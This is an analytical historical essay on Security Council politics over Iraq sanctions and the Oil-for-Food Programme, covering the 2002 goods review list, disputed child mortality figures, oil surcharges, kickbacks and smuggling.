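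4. If the experts found a listed item, the committee had ten working days to rule on it. The item was approved if the committee did nothing, and the supplier could ship the rest of the contract in the meantime.

The United States could still object to a listed item but could no longer hold up a whole contract because of one part. The measures against smuggling were gone. Mikhail Bogdanov, a Russian diplomat, told Iraqi visitors that Russia had seen the planned cordon around Iraq's borders "emasculated", according to the Jamestown Foundation. He was probably giving Russia too much credit, since the Congressional Research Service (2002) attributed the loss of these measures to resistance from Iraq's neighbors, who profited from the smuggling.

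### The release of blocked contracts

The United States could also offer to release Iraqi import contracts that it was blocking in the 661 Committee. By early 2002 these were worth nearly $5 billion, up from about $3 billion the previous summer. It released some of them when doing so suited it.

| Date | Contracts released | What was under negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2001 | About $800 million, from several countries | The one-month extension of the Programme |
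| Last week of June 2001 | About $80 million, all Chinese | The list that four permanent members agreed on 29 June |
| December 2001 to January 2002 | Over $200 million promised, all Russian, including $147 million released on 9 January | American and Russian talks on the list |
| By the end of March 2002 | Over $700 million in total, all Russian | The Moscow agreement of 28 March |

The figures for 2001 come from Lynch, who obtained some of the UN's internal records. Russia dropped its objection to the one-month extension on 1 June, and Washington announced the $800 million release hours later. Companies from four Council members (Russia, China, France and Tunisia) got more than $200 million of it.

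The Chinese release included a $28 million mobile phone contract for Huawei, four months after American officials had accused the company of helping Iraq's air defenses. The United States also let through $34,000 of cable that it had blocked because it might be used in chemical or biological weapons. China's deputy ambassador, Shen Guofang, said the Americans had "promised to take care of some of our concerns". A senior American official denied any quid pro quo and said Washington wanted to show Council members that the new system would bring a real change.

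Accounts differ on the value of the Russian contracts released. Yuri Fedotov of the Russian foreign ministry said that the March agreement freed $740 million of contracts. Isachenkov (2002) reported for the Associated Press that John Wolf, the chief American negotiator, said officials had processed more than $700 million over the previous five months and that this was "separate" from the resolution. MERIP's *Sanctions Renewed on Iraq* (2002) mentions only $200 million released in late March. The figures are consistent if the larger ones include the winter releases. Some of the contracts may have been released even later, because PBS (2002) reported on 14 May that the new rules could free more than $700 million of Russian goods.

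Russian officials had put the total blocked at $860 million in the autumn, so $740 million was about 86 percent of it. Wolf's denial is hard to accept. Lynch reported that American officials had told Moscow in January that its contracts would move faster if it endorsed the list. A diplomat told the Financial Times that the March release was Washington's boldest use yet of holds "to buy political agreement". Either the contracts were a serious military risk and the United States was trading some of its security for votes, or they were not and it had been blocking ordinary goods, as France, Russia and China complained.

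### Why Russia changed its mind

The released contracts were probably not enough on their own to win Russia's support. Russia backed the plan even though Tariq Aziz had warned visiting Russian lawmakers on 1 April that their country's trade under the Programme could fall by more than half if it did (Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Lawmakers Get an Earful in Baghdad*). Russian firms had been signing between $1.4 billion and $2 billion of contracts every six months, so Iraq was threatening to take away roughly as much business every six months as Washington had released once.

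A UN official told Wagner that the list had hardly changed between June and November 2001, which suggests that Russia's objection had been about trade and that something other than the list had changed. The official credited Russia's relations with Washington, which had improved greatly since the attacks of 11 September. An American official gave more weight to France and China, whose full support for the list had left Russia isolated.

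Goodwill after the September 11 attacks does not fully explain the change either, since Lavrov was still resisting in January, four months later. Between his alternative text and the March agreement, the United States negotiated seriously and contracts were released. Patient argument may also have helped. Carne Ross, who handled Iraq at Britain's UN mission, recalled that Britain made considerable progress when its foreign secretary went through the Russian objections with Ivanov point by point (Ross (2010), in *Testimony to the Chilcot Inquiry*).

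The prospect of war also changed Russia's calculation. In January 2002, President George W. Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil". Fedotov said Russia backed the new sanctions partly to make it harder for the Americans to justify an attack. Dmitri Trenin, a military analyst in Moscow, thought Russian leaders knew they could not prevent an attack and wanted any new Iraqi government to honor Iraq's obligations to Russia (Baker 2002, *US and Russia*). On either view, Russia could rely less on Iraq's promises than in 2001, because the government making them might not last. American officials had reportedly hinted that Russia's debt and oil contracts would be safer if Moscow cooperated.

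Russia seems to have blocked the reform in 2001 for commercial reasons, at a time when it risked little by annoying Washington. By 2002 the United States could offer Russia both trade and a better relationship, and Russia had less reason to rely on Baghdad. Greenstock's account implies that Russia's decisive objection was the lack of a clear way out of the sanctions for Iraq, but Resolution 1409 offered no clearer one and Russia still accepted it. Sawers's explanation is also incomplete, because Iraq repeated its threat in 2002 and Russia accepted the reform anyway.

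### The effect on American policy

Ross told the Iraq Inquiry that Russia's refusal had made the United States more suspicious of the Security Council. American officials felt that Russia had blocked them even when they were trying to ease the sanctions. He said this gave "a lot of ammunition" to neoconservatives and others who argued that nothing could be done through the UN. He thought that, at a critical time, it had weakened the American intention to contain Iraq through the Council and UNMOVIC.

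Ross took part in these negotiations, but he was judging opinion in Washington from New York. He did not blame Russia alone. In his written evidence he denied that containment was collapsing and said that more diplomatic effort, above all by the United States, could have sustained it for some time. By the time Russia agreed to the reform, the Bush administration was already considering an invasion.

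## Did commerce or humanitarian principle drive the three governments?

Russia seems to have put its trade ahead of relief for Iraqi civilians in June 2001, but one decision is weak evidence of motives over a whole decade. The humanitarian case against the sanctions was strong, and it was made by people with no stake in Iraqi oil. France, Russia and China had also objected to the sanctions for years before Iraq could offer them any oil.

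### The Council's own humanitarian panel

In January 1999 the Security Council asked one of Celso Amorim's three panels to assess living conditions in Iraq. Amorim and four UN officials met seven times and heard from UN agencies, the Red Cross and others, but did not visit the country. The United Nations' *Report of the second panel* (1999) found that only 41 percent of Iraqis had regular access to clean water. Power stations were producing less than half their designed output. Malnutrition among children under five had risen from 12 percent in 1991 to 23 percent in 1996.

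The panel credited the Oil-for-Food Programme with averting major food shortages. But it said that even if every shipment arrived on time, the Programme could meet only "a small fraction of the priority needs". Repairing the electricity system alone would cost $7 billion, about twice what the Programme could spend on relief in six months.

The panel held Iraq responsible for the original crisis. About $275 million of medical supplies were sitting in Iraqi warehouses, and the panel could not tell whether the government was withholding them or managing them badly. Still, it concluded that Iraqis would not be suffering such deprivation without the war and the prolonged sanctions.

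Western diplomats disputed the report within hours, according to a press account kept by the Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN. They objected that many of the statistics came from Iraq and that nobody had confirmed them. Their doubts were reasonable, because the report puts infant mortality in 1989 at 65 per 1,000 births and under-five mortality that year at about 30. The second figure can't be lower than the first, since under-five deaths include infant deaths. Benon Sevan, a member of the panel, was receiving Iraqi oil allocations at the time, as the Volcker inquiry later found.

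Neither problem is enough to reject the panel's conclusion, because others reached it separately. The Red Cross, which had its own staff in Baghdad, warned in May 1999 of a "steady deterioration of living conditions" that aid alone could not reverse. Human Rights Watch (2000) cited that warning when it called the situation alarming.

Three senior UN officials who had seen the effects of the sanctions at first hand resigned over them. None came from France, Russia or China. Denis Halliday, an Irishman who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, resigned in 1998 and said that the sanctions were destroying an entire society. His German successor, Hans von Sponeck, had told the panel that teachers and doctors were leaving their professions to drive taxis or emigrate. He resigned in February 2000, and Jutta Burghardt, the head of the World Food Programme in Iraq, followed within days.

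### The goods that Washington and London held up

Critics of the sanctions could also point to the holds that members of the 661 Committee placed on goods for Iraq. In November 2000 contracts worth about $2.2 billion were on hold, Peter Hain told the British parliament (Hansard 2000). Britain was responsible for $0.3 billion of this and the United States for most of the rest. By February 2002 the total had reached $5.32 billion, about 14 percent of the value of everything Iraq had applied to buy for the centre and south.

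Washington defended its holds on security grounds. In March 2000 its delegate told the Council that more than a third of them were in place because suppliers had not explained what the goods were or who would use them, according to International Information Programs, a State Department service. That defense weakened over time. Benon Sevan later told the Council that suppliers had answered the questions on $1.86 billion of the contracts more than 60 days earlier and had heard nothing back (*Statement by Benon V. Sevan*, 2002). Many of the blocked items, such as computers, were on sale in Baghdad's shops, according to Sevan, so the holds on them did little for security.

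But lifting the holds would not have brought all of these goods to Iraq. Sevan's office had already approved another $1.6 billion of contracts that it could not pay for, because Iraqi oil exports had fallen. Iraq also caused delays. When Hain gave his figures, Iraqi officials were reportedly holding back $1.1 billion of goods that the committee had approved.

### The 1999 child mortality survey

The most influential evidence of suffering was a survey that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, carried out between February and May 1999. In the Kurdish north, which Baghdad did not control, UNICEF supervised the work directly. In the centre and south, home to more than 80 percent of the population, the Iraqi government supplied the field staff. The interviewers there were women doctors and recent medical graduates. They visited about 24,000 households and asked women who had ever married about all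 their births and any of their children who had died. Independent experts reviewed the procedures and the data and found nothing wrong.

UNICEF's *Iraq Surveys Show 'Humanitarian Emergency'* (1999) reported in August that children under five in the centre and south were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (2000), Mohamed Ali and Iqbal Shah's analysis of the data in The Lancet, found that under-five mortality there had risen from 56 deaths per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. In the north it had fallen from 80 to 72. Carol Bellamy, UNICEF's director, said that half a million fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

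Both sides in the Council could use these numbers. Opponents of the sanctions cited the rise in the south. The United States cited the contrast with the north, which was under the same embargo, as evidence that Saddam Hussein's government was to blame. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) objected that Iraq's persecution of the Kurds had pushed up deaths in the north in the late 1980s, which made the later figures there look better. The north also received more money per person under the Programme, and its border was easier to trade across.

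The figures for the centre and south were false. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) compared the UNICEF survey with three large surveys carried out after Saddam Hussein's fall. All three put under-five mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise after 1990.

| Survey | Size | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births |
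|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | 16,076 births | 43 before 1991, 128 in January–August 1991 |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, Baghdad, 1995 | Small | 33 before the sanctions, about 245 after |
| UNICEF, centre and south, 1999 | About 24,000 households | 56 in 1984–89, 131 in 1994–99 |
| UN-backed surveys, all Iraq, 2004, 2006 and 2011 | 21,000, 18,000 and 36,000 households | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

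Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the survey to get the sanctions lifted. They cannot say whether it pressed interviewers to record deaths that had not happened or changed the data afterwards. A working group of the Volcker inquiry had already suspected tampering in 2005, after studying a 1997 Iraqi census. The UN lowered its own estimates in 2009 without drawing attention to the change.

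Their case is convincing. The later surveys cover the whole country, but the north was so small that the national rate would still have been about 120 if the 1999 results were right. Mothers do forget or leave out some deaths when asked years later, and the organizers of the 2004 survey were worried enough about this to interview every household again. But for a true rate of 120 to show up as 40, mothers would have had to leave out two of every three deaths in three separate surveys.

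GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* rejects the finding and cites the funeral processions that Iraqis held for children almost every day. Frequent funerals are poor evidence that child mortality rose. Tony Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that a rate of 130 meant about 90,000 deaths a year, so even a rate of 40 would have meant about 28,000, or more than 75 a day. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, a recent comparison of many countries, gives a better reason for caution. It found that sanctions in general substantially harm health, but the effects were strongest for unilateral and American sanctions, so it does not show that the UN's embargo doubled child mortality in Iraq.

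Much of the humanitarian case holds even after the correction to the mortality figures. Iraqis had still lost clean water and electricity, and Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. They think food rationing and smuggling helped keep children alive. They also write that the sanctions were a very small part of the troubles Saddam Hussein brought on Iraq. But sanctions can ruin a family without killing a child, so mortality figures cannot support so broad a judgment.

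### What people believed at the time

France, Russia and China did not have the later surveys when they abstained on resolution 1284 in December 1999. At the time, almost every independent body accepted UNICEF's numbers. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated them, while noting that UNICEF had not specifically blamed the sanctions in its survey. The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* examined the rival estimates carefully and counted Ali and Shah's article among the two most reliable studies.

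Defenders of the sanctions also believed the reports of child deaths. In 1996 an American interviewer asked Madeleine Albright whether the sanctions were worth the lives of half a million children. She answered that "the price is worth it" and did not dispute the number, though she later regretted the reply. In 2010 Blair was still citing a child mortality rate of 130 per 1,000. A French or Chinese diplomat who spoke of dying children in 1999 was therefore repeating what the best-informed people believed, and the later discovery of fraud in the mortality data is not evidence that the diplomat was insincere.

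A 1995 survey in Baghdad produced an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, which the press reported widely. When researchers returned to the same mothers with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths. One of the original researchers published a correction in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed it. Governments that wanted the sanctions to end had little reason to check the figures, and Iraq counted on that. If the mortality figures did influence France, Russia or China, then part of their concern was a product of Iraqi deception.

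### Three explanations and what they predict

Nile Gardiner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes the most forceful case that commerce was the motive. In *The Final Volcker Oil for Food Report* (2005), he argues that Saddam Hussein used the Programme to manipulate the Council by buying the support of influential people in Russia and France. He also thinks powerful interests in both countries opposed the 2003 invasion because it would open Baghdad's files. If he is right, the countries with the most money at stake should have objected most to the sanctions, and they should have protected their companies even when doing so harmed civilians.

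Halliday is the best evidence that a person could oppose the sanctions on principle. Among the governments, France made the argument best. According to the United Nations record, Alain Dejammet told the Council in December 1999 that the sanctions were striking at the people of Iraq and that it could not abandon its responsibility in a "real humanitarian disaster". Jacques Chirac had said much the same to Blair in private, where he had no public audience to impress. If a government was acting on this principle, we would expect it to object more as the evidence of suffering grew, and to accept relief for civilians even at a cost to its own exporters.

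Sarah Graham-Brown saw rivalry with Washington as a motive as early as 1995, when she wrote for MERIP that Iraq was one of the places where Russia had chosen to reassert itself as a world power. A government driven by this rivalry would resist most when the United States acted alone or claimed the right to judge Iraq by itself, and would soften when relations with Washington improved.

### Which came first, the dissent or the trade?

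Graham-Brown dates the open split to late 1993, when Iraq stopped discussing the limited oil sales that the Council had offered and began seeking a complete end to the sanctions. France and Russia encouraged this, and China generally supported it. The allocations that Gardiner mainly describes came later, so they cannot have caused the dissent. But the debts and the talks about oilfields came before the split, so a broader commercial explanation is still possible.

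The humanitarian explanation also fits the dates poorly. In April 1991, when Iraq had just been through a war and two uprisings and its civilians were in desperate need, France, China and the Soviet Union voted to keep the sanctions. When the three began to dissent, they argued mainly about weapons inspections and the wording of resolution 687. A government whose main concern was Iraqi civilians would also have pressed Baghdad in 1993 to accept the limited oil sales, which would have paid for food and medicine. France and Russia may have done so privately, but by encouraging Iraq to expect a complete end to the sanctions, they gave it a reason to hold out. All three did vote for the improved offer, resolution 986, in 1995.

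Trade and opposition to the sanctions also reinforced each other. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that Iraq steered business to states that already opposed the sanctions, and a government could then lose that business by changing its position. Russia's commercial stake in 2001 was partly a result of the position it had taken in 1994, and gave it a reason to keep that position.

### Countries with similar stakes that voted differently

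Other countries also had money at stake in Iraq, which allows a rough test of the commercial explanation. The table uses the list of debts, oil contracts and talks over oil fields that Rachel Ingber compiled for the Washington Institute in late 1997. The last column shows votes on the two resolutions that most clearly divided the Council, 1134 in October 1997 and 1284 in December 1999.

| Country | Iraqi debt, end of 1990 | Oil under contract, late 1997 | Main oilfield interest | Vote |
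|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $5 billion | 36.7 million barrels | West Qurna | Abstained on both |
| France | $4.7 billion | 11.5 million barrels | Majnoon, Nahr Umar | Abstained on both |
| China | Not listed | Not listed | Al-Ahdab | Abstained on both |
| Japan | $3 billion | None listed | Gharraf | For 1134 |
| Italy | $10.8 billion | 2.7 million barrels | Nasiriyah | Not on the Council |
| Netherlands | Not listed | 14.4 million barrels | Ratawi | For 1284 |
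| Canada | Not listed | Not listed | Ratawi | For 1284 |
| Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | Ratawi | Abstained on 1284 |
| Kenya | Not listed | Not listed | None listed | Abstained on 1134 |

Japan is the hardest case to explain if debts drove the dissent. By the Paris Club's figures, Iraq owed Japan about $4.1 billion, more than it owed Russia or France. Several Japanese companies were discussing oilfields, and Japan imported nearly all its oil. Yet Japan voted for resolution 1134 and joined Britain in sponsoring resolution 1154 the following March. A few months later, Iraq stopped allocating oil directly to Japanese companies.

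Italy is a less informative case because it left the Council at the end of 1996 and never had to vote on the disputed resolutions. Ingber's figure for Iraq's debt to Italy also looks far too high, since the Paris Club put the Italian claim at about $1.7 billion. But Italian companies did good business with Iraq, and Italy did not campaign against the sanctions as France did. In January 2000 Italian companies held five approved oil contracts and French companies held four, according to a UN report on ReliefWeb. Iraq also allocated more than 27 million barrels of oil in the name of Roberto Formigoni, the president of the Lombardy region, over twice as much as it allocated in the name of Charles Pasqua in France. Formigoni denied benefiting.

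Malaysia, the only elected member to abstain on resolution 1284, had a small commercial motive, so its abstention doesn't show that a country could dissent without one. Its state oil company, Petronas, had discussed the Ratawi field and a block in the western desert, and Malaysian companies held two approved oil contracts a few weeks after the vote.

But Shell and two Canadian companies were also discussing Ratawi, and the Netherlands and Canada both voted for the resolution, so countries whose companies were interested in the same field voted differently. The Dutch ambassador was the sharpest critic of the abstainers, even though Dutch-registered companies had contracted for more oil than French ones in 1997. Hasmy Agam, the Malaysian ambassador, said that nine years of punitive sanctions was too long and complained of controls that hurt innocent civilians. Malaysia is mainly Muslim, and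 sympathy for Iraqis probably mattered more than Petronas's prospects.

Kenya is a cleaner example. It abstained in 1997 and criticized the bombing in 1998, and no Kenyan company appears anywhere in Ingber's compilation.

Ties with Washington match the votes better than commercial stakes do. Japan, Canada and the Netherlands were American allies, and all three voted with the United States. France was also an ally, but it had a long tradition of resisting American leadership. In defense of the commercial explanation, Iraq did court permanent members because their votes mattered most, so Japan had less to gain from dissent than Russia did. But because of the reverse veto, even Russia could not give Iraq what it wanted most, an end to the sanctions.

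### When relief and trade conflicted

The kickbacks on imports gave Saddam Hussein's government cash it could spend as it liked. Suppliers usually raised their prices to recover them, which left the UN account with less to spend on food and medicine. A government that put Iraqi civilians first had every reason to stop the kickbacks, so how each government responded to them is a good test of its priorities.

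France learned of the demand for kickbacks in November 2000, when Iraq's trade minister told companies at a Baghdad fair to pay 10 percent into Iraqi accounts abroad, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee. Russian officials told the inquiry that they had wanted proven facts, not rumors. An American official recalled that Russia typically dismissed the subject when it came up in the 661 Committee. Chinese officials said that none of their companies had complained. The United States proposed warning every supplier that kickbacks were illegal, but the 661 Committee never approved it.

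The United States and Britain did not do much better at stopping kickbacks. The Nation's *UN Oil for Food ‘Scandal’* reports that UN staff alerted the committee to suspicious prices more than seventy times. The United States was blocking billions of dollars of goods on security grounds, but never blocked a contract to stop a kickback. Britain told the inquiry that other members were already attacking it over its holds on contracts, and that it could not have sustained more on price alone. The inaction over kickbacks is therefore weak evidence that Russia or France was protecting its own companies. It does suggest that none of the five permanent members put protecting the money for Iraqi civilians first.

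Resolution 1284 also tested whether humanitarian principle drove the three governments. It adopted much of what the humanitarian panel had recommended, including a first step towards letting Iraq spend some of the money locally. Its relief measures were the most generous the Council had offered so far, yet France, Russia and China abstained. They knew the resolution would pass without them, so their abstentions did Iraqi civilians no harm. All three also wanted it to go further. But a government that ranked relief first could have voted for it and stated its objections afterwards.

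The conflict was sharper in June 2001, because Russia could block the relief as well as decline to endorse it. Russia refused the smart sanctions plan, while France and China agreed to the list of goods after winning cuts that helped their exporters. Russia's concern for civilians was also selective in other ways. In the winter of 1999–2000, its army bombarded the Chechen capital, Grozny, while its diplomats deplored the harm to ordinary Iraqis. This makes a general humanitarian principle an unlikely motive, though it does not prove that the diplomats were lying about Iraq.

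### Where the motives overlapped

Humanitarian and commercial motives would often have led to the same policy. The panel recommended that the Council let foreign companies sign production-sharing agreements with Iraq under UN supervision. The companies would pay for repairs to the oil industry, which would free up to $300 million of the Programme's money for humanitarian supplies. The panel also suggested allowing private investment in oil, farming and other civilian industries. France supported foreign investment in Iraqi oil, which Total needed. Such investment was also a sound way to revive the economy, so French support for it doesn't show which motive was stronger. Diplomats expected the United States and Britain to object, according to another press report at the Global Policy Forum, although Britain soon included the idea in its own proposals.

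When France and Russia resisted the 661 Committee's oil pricing policy, they were likewise defending both money for civilians and their oil traders' margins. In early 2002, to eliminate the surcharges, the committee was setting prices only after the oil was loaded. Iraq's exports were then about 35 percent below what it could have sustained, and Sevan expected the Programme to fall close to $1 billion short of its budget for that six-month phase. He blamed both the pricing policy and the buyers' insistence on excessive profits.

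The three governments' votes don't show whether commerce or principle drove them, because they voted alike on the main resolutions from 1997 to 1999, except once, when France refused to take part. Russian companies bought more than four times as much oil as French ones over the life of the Programme, but Russia's larger stake never produced a different vote in those years. The differences appeared in private bargaining and in 2001, when France accepted some risk to its business with Iraq to support the American plan and Russia would not.

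Even if Iraq had owed them nothing and offered them no contracts, France, Russia and China would probably still have objected to sanctions that the United States meant to keep whatever Iraq did. Kenya objected with no visible reward, and Russia and China had their own reasons to fear a Security Council that the United States could ignore. It seems less likely that Russia would have blocked relief for civilians in 2001 if it had had no trade to lose.

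## How much enforcement did the split cost?

France, Russia and China never got the sanctions lifted. The Council ended them in May 2003, after Saddam Hussein's fall, and until then most of Iraq's oil income went into the UN account. But the split weakened enforcement. The 661 Committee never agreed on a way to stop the illegal surcharges on oil or the kickbacks on imports, and no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq from December 1998 to November 2002. The three governments were only partly to blame. Washington and London tolerated some of the largest breaches, and Iraq would probably have kept the inspectors out for much of that time even if the Council had been united.

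### Missed warnings about the oil trade

The 661 Committee relied on oil experts, called overseers, to check that Iraq was selling its oil at a fair price. Its rules called for at least four, but two had left by June 1998, and the United States and China quarrelled over their replacements. China believed an earlier agreement gave it the next vacancy, while the United States thought the agreement covered only an additional fifth post. American officials also did not trust a team of Russian, French and Chinese overseers. After the French overseer resigned in June 1999, a Russian, Alexandre Kramar, did the job alone for more than a year. The Independent Inquiry Committee, which reconstructed these disputes from UN papers and interviews with diplomats, found that the vacancies had weakened oversight of the oil sales.

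In November 1998 Platts Oilgram News, a trade newsletter, warned that Iraq was pricing its oil too low and that unknown middlemen could use the extra profit to pay kickbacks. Kramar dismissed the article as groundless. He later told the inquiry that David Chalmers of Bayoil, which financed many of Vladimir Zhirinovsky's purchases, had told him what he knew about its author. In 2005 American prosecutors charged Chalmers with taking part in a scheme to pay surcharges. The American mission also had a copy of the article, but the inquiry found no sign that the mission had passed the warning to the rest of the committee.

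### How Russia held up action on the surcharges

In November 2000 Iraq asked the UN to let it collect 1.5 euros a barrel outside the UN account for the upkeep of its oil industry. France joined the United States and Britain in refusing, and Iraq went on collecting the money secretly. On 13 December all the overseers, including Kramar, told the committee that buyers had reported demands for surcharges. The United States wanted to warn every buyer not to pay. Russia objected that nobody had officially confirmed the surcharges, but it gave way within two days and the overseers sent the warning. The committee did not agree on any other remedy.

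In February 2001 an overseer told the committee that many of Iraq's customers had no equipment beyond a telephone and a fax machine. He suggested requiring buyers to show assets of about $100 million. The French delegate said a reliable source had told him that every customer had to pay a surcharge. A trader had explained to French diplomats in Baghdad how he paid it.

The United States, with British support, proposed in March that buyers should register again and prove their experience and credit. France, Russia and China objected. France and China thought the plan put too much of the burden on buyers and too little on the refiners who used the oil, and France said it contradicted the committee's procedures. Russia claimed there was still no evidence, though the French delegate had described some less than three weeks earlier. Russia did not say it had asked its own companies, some of them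 state-owned, about surcharges.

France then moved closer to the American position. In April it said it could support the spirit of the proposal if the committee also dealt with the holds on imports and the harm that sanctions did to other countries. Later that spring France and Britain each proposed screening buyers as part of the smart sanctions negotiations, but those negotiations failed. In September the French delegate suggested that the committee decide by majority vote, but nobody took up the idea.

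Governments could also have removed doubtful companies from the list of approved buyers without waiting for the committee. A French official told the inquiry that Britain had registered about 100 of the 735 companies on the list, many of them under the names of unknown individuals. British officials replied that their rules let them remove a company only if they could show wrongdoing.

### How retroactive pricing ended the surcharges

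The committee usually approved prices a month in advance, so when the market rose, buyers made extra profit from which they could pay a surcharge. Iraq took advantage of this, asking for nineteen downward price revisions and only three upward ones between December 2000 and July 2001.

In August 2001 Britain began approving prices for only ten days at a time, and soon compromised with the United States on fifteen. France supported a shorter period, but Russia and China objected. Russia argued that the committee had no authority over companies' profits because the sanctions "were not against companies, but against Iraq". The overseers thought a profit of about five cents a barrel was appropriate, but the middlemen's margin had rarely fallen below thirty cents since December 2000.

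In October the United States and Britain gave up trying to reach agreement and began withholding their approval of each month's price until the oil had been loaded and its market value was known. Russia and China protested but could not stop them, because every member had to consent to a price. The same consensus rule had protected the surcharges for a year, since every earlier remedy needed Russia's agreement, but the United States and Britain could withhold their approval without it.

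The surcharges continued for almost another year, since many buyers left their oil unloaded rather than accept a smaller profit. In August 2002 Russia told the committee that Iraq would abolish the surcharges if retroactive pricing ended and Iraq received some cash for its oil industry. This was an admission that the surcharges existed, although Russian officials still told the inquiry in 2005 that evidence for them was lacking. Iraq dropped the surcharges in September without getting either concession. By mid-October its legal exports had risen to eight times their level in the first week of September. The growing threat of invasion may also have influenced Iraq, which needed diplomatic support that autumn, but the offer Russia relayed suggests that retroactive pricing was hurting Iraq.

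This was an expensive way to stop the surcharges. Iraq sold about 158 million fewer barrels through the Programme in 2002 than in 2001, which would have been worth roughly $3 billion at the Programme's average price. Iraq stopped its exports for about a month in each of those years, so the stoppages do not explain the drop. The surcharges brought Iraq only $229 million, though they also drove away customers and cost the UN account more than $2 billion in the first three months. Screening buyers in the spring of 2001 would probably have cost Iraqi civilians much less. Russia's obstruction may therefore have done the most harm by leaving the United States and Britain without a more precise way to stop the surcharges.

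### Why nobody stopped the kickbacks

The kickbacks on imports earned Iraq about seven times as much as the surcharges, but the committee gave them much less attention. When it discussed the American proposals in April 2001, France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions from their capitals, and the inquiry found no record that either ever answered the committee. A UN customs expert also pointed out that the warning Washington wanted to send would have prohibited some transport payments that UN lawyers considered legal. She thought that imports of food and other goods might stop as a result.

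That month Britain sent UN staff a list of fifteen contracts with suspicious payment clauses. Fourteen were approved, and suppliers delivered on eleven. The Independent Inquiry Committee later found evidence that Iraq had charged kickbacks on ten of the eleven. Britain had placed holds on only a few of the contracts, because Iraqis needed the goods, and it lifted those holds after about a day. It did not show the list to the full committee because the list would have been "yet another agenda item in limbo". The committee held about thirty more formal meetings before it discussed kickbacks again, in October 2003, after Saddam Hussein had lost power.

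An American official told the inquiry that the United States was trying to maintain and improve the sanctions while a strong bloc tried to weaken them, and "we cancelled each other out". That fairly describes the dispute over surcharges, but it does not excuse the inaction on kickbacks, because any member could have placed a hold on an overpriced contract. Of the seventy or more contracts that UN staff had flagged, the inquiry found only one that the United States or Britain had held because of its price. It pointed out that Iraq could have used the cash from kickbacks to buy smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold for their possible military use.

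### Where Iraq's illegal income came from

Iraq earned much more by selling oil outside the Oil-for-Food Programme than from the corruption within it, which became a scandal. The income figures in the table are the Independent Inquiry Committee's estimates for 1997 to 2003. The last column draws on the inquiry's account of what the 661 Committee did.

| Source | Income | Share | Who let it continue |
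|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan | $3.38 billion | 33% | The whole committee, with American tolerance |
| Oil sold to Syria | $3.13 billion | 31% | France and Russia were reluctant to act, and Syria could block an inquiry from 2002 |
| Kickbacks on imports | $1.58 billion | 16% | All five permanent members |
| Private cross-border sales | $1.03 billion | 10% | Unclear |
| Oil sold to Turkey | $0.81 billion | 8% | The whole committee, with American tolerance |
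| Surcharges on oil | $0.23 billion | 2% | Mainly Russia |
| Oil sold to Egypt | $0.04 billion | Under 1% | Unclear |

Iraq therefore made about $1.8 billion inside the Programme and $8.4 billion outside it. It had earned another $2.6 billion from Jordan before the Programme began.

The 661 Committee "took note" of Jordan's purchases without ever approving them, which gave Jordan enough cover to continue. When Turkey asked for permission to trade with Iraq in 1996, the committee put off a decision for several years and then dropped the subject from its agenda. Britain and the Netherlands tried in 1999 to bring Turkey's trade into the Programme, but too few Council members supported them.

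Syria's trade was newer, and it grew quickly after an old pipeline from Iraq's northern fields reopened in November 2000. The committee could not agree even to send Syria a letter asking about the pipeline. The United States objected to Syria's trade while tolerating Jordan's and Turkey's, and France and Russia were reluctant to act against Syria. Washington's exceptions for its friends must have made it harder to argue that Syria should stop.

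The United States sometimes did more than tolerate the smuggling. Democracy Now! (2005) quoted a US Senate investigation that said that "on occasion" the United States had "facilitated the illicit oil sales". It also reported that 52 percent of the kickbacks Iraq collected came through American oil purchases. In early 2003, just before it invaded, the United States helped Jordan take 7.7 million barrels from an Iraqi terminal in the Persian Gulf that the UN had not approved for exports. The deal earned Saddam Hussein's government nearly $54 million, and the inquiry called it the largest single series of smuggling transactions of the Programme years.

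The trade with neighbors was less useful to Iraq than these totals imply. Only about $3.2 billion of the $8.4 billion reached Iraq as cash, since neighbors also paid in goods and Iraq used part of its oil to repay debts. If only cash counts, surcharges and kickbacks made up about 36 percent of Iraq's illegal income instead of 18 percent. Iraq probably needed cash most to buy banned goods secretly, so the Programme's corruption was more dangerous than its share of the total suggests. But the goods neighbors traded for oil also crossed the border without UN inspection.

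### Four years without inspectors

Iraq did not build a new arsenal of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons while the inspectors were away. It did develop a missile that flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and UNMOVIC was destroying those missiles when the war began. The inspectors' absence did more harm by cutting off information. UN inspectors had been monitoring nearly 200 sites just for possible biological weapons work. After December 1998 nobody could check what was happening there, and American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons. Inspectors returned in November 2002, less than four months before the invasion.

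Iraq's refusal to accept inspectors did not depend on French, Russian and Chinese support. Iraq rejected long-term monitoring from October 1991 until November 1993, before the Council openly split. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, it objected to monitoring without an end date because it equated having inspectors in the country with remaining under sanctions. It stopped all of UNSCOM's work in October 1998, just when Russia and France had obtained the review that was supposed to lead to sanctions relief. Iraq gave way when it faced a serious threat of force, in November 1998 and again in September 2002. The second time, it agreed to readmit inspectors before the Council had passed resolution 1441.

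The three governments may still have made it easier for Iraq to hold out between 1999 and 2002. By abstaining on resolution 1284, they showed Baghdad that three permanent members disliked the terms it was rejecting, and Iraq could hope that the sanctions would collapse before it had to let inspectors in. But Iraq could also hold out because it was selling so much oil. *Regime Strategic Intent* credits the Oil-for-Food Programme with rescuing Iraq's economy from "terminal decline", and Britain and the United States had supported the Programme's expansion. Part of the pressure on Iraq was therefore lost because the Council let it sell oil to feed its people, and a united Council would also have had to choose between feeding Iraqis and keeping up the pressure.

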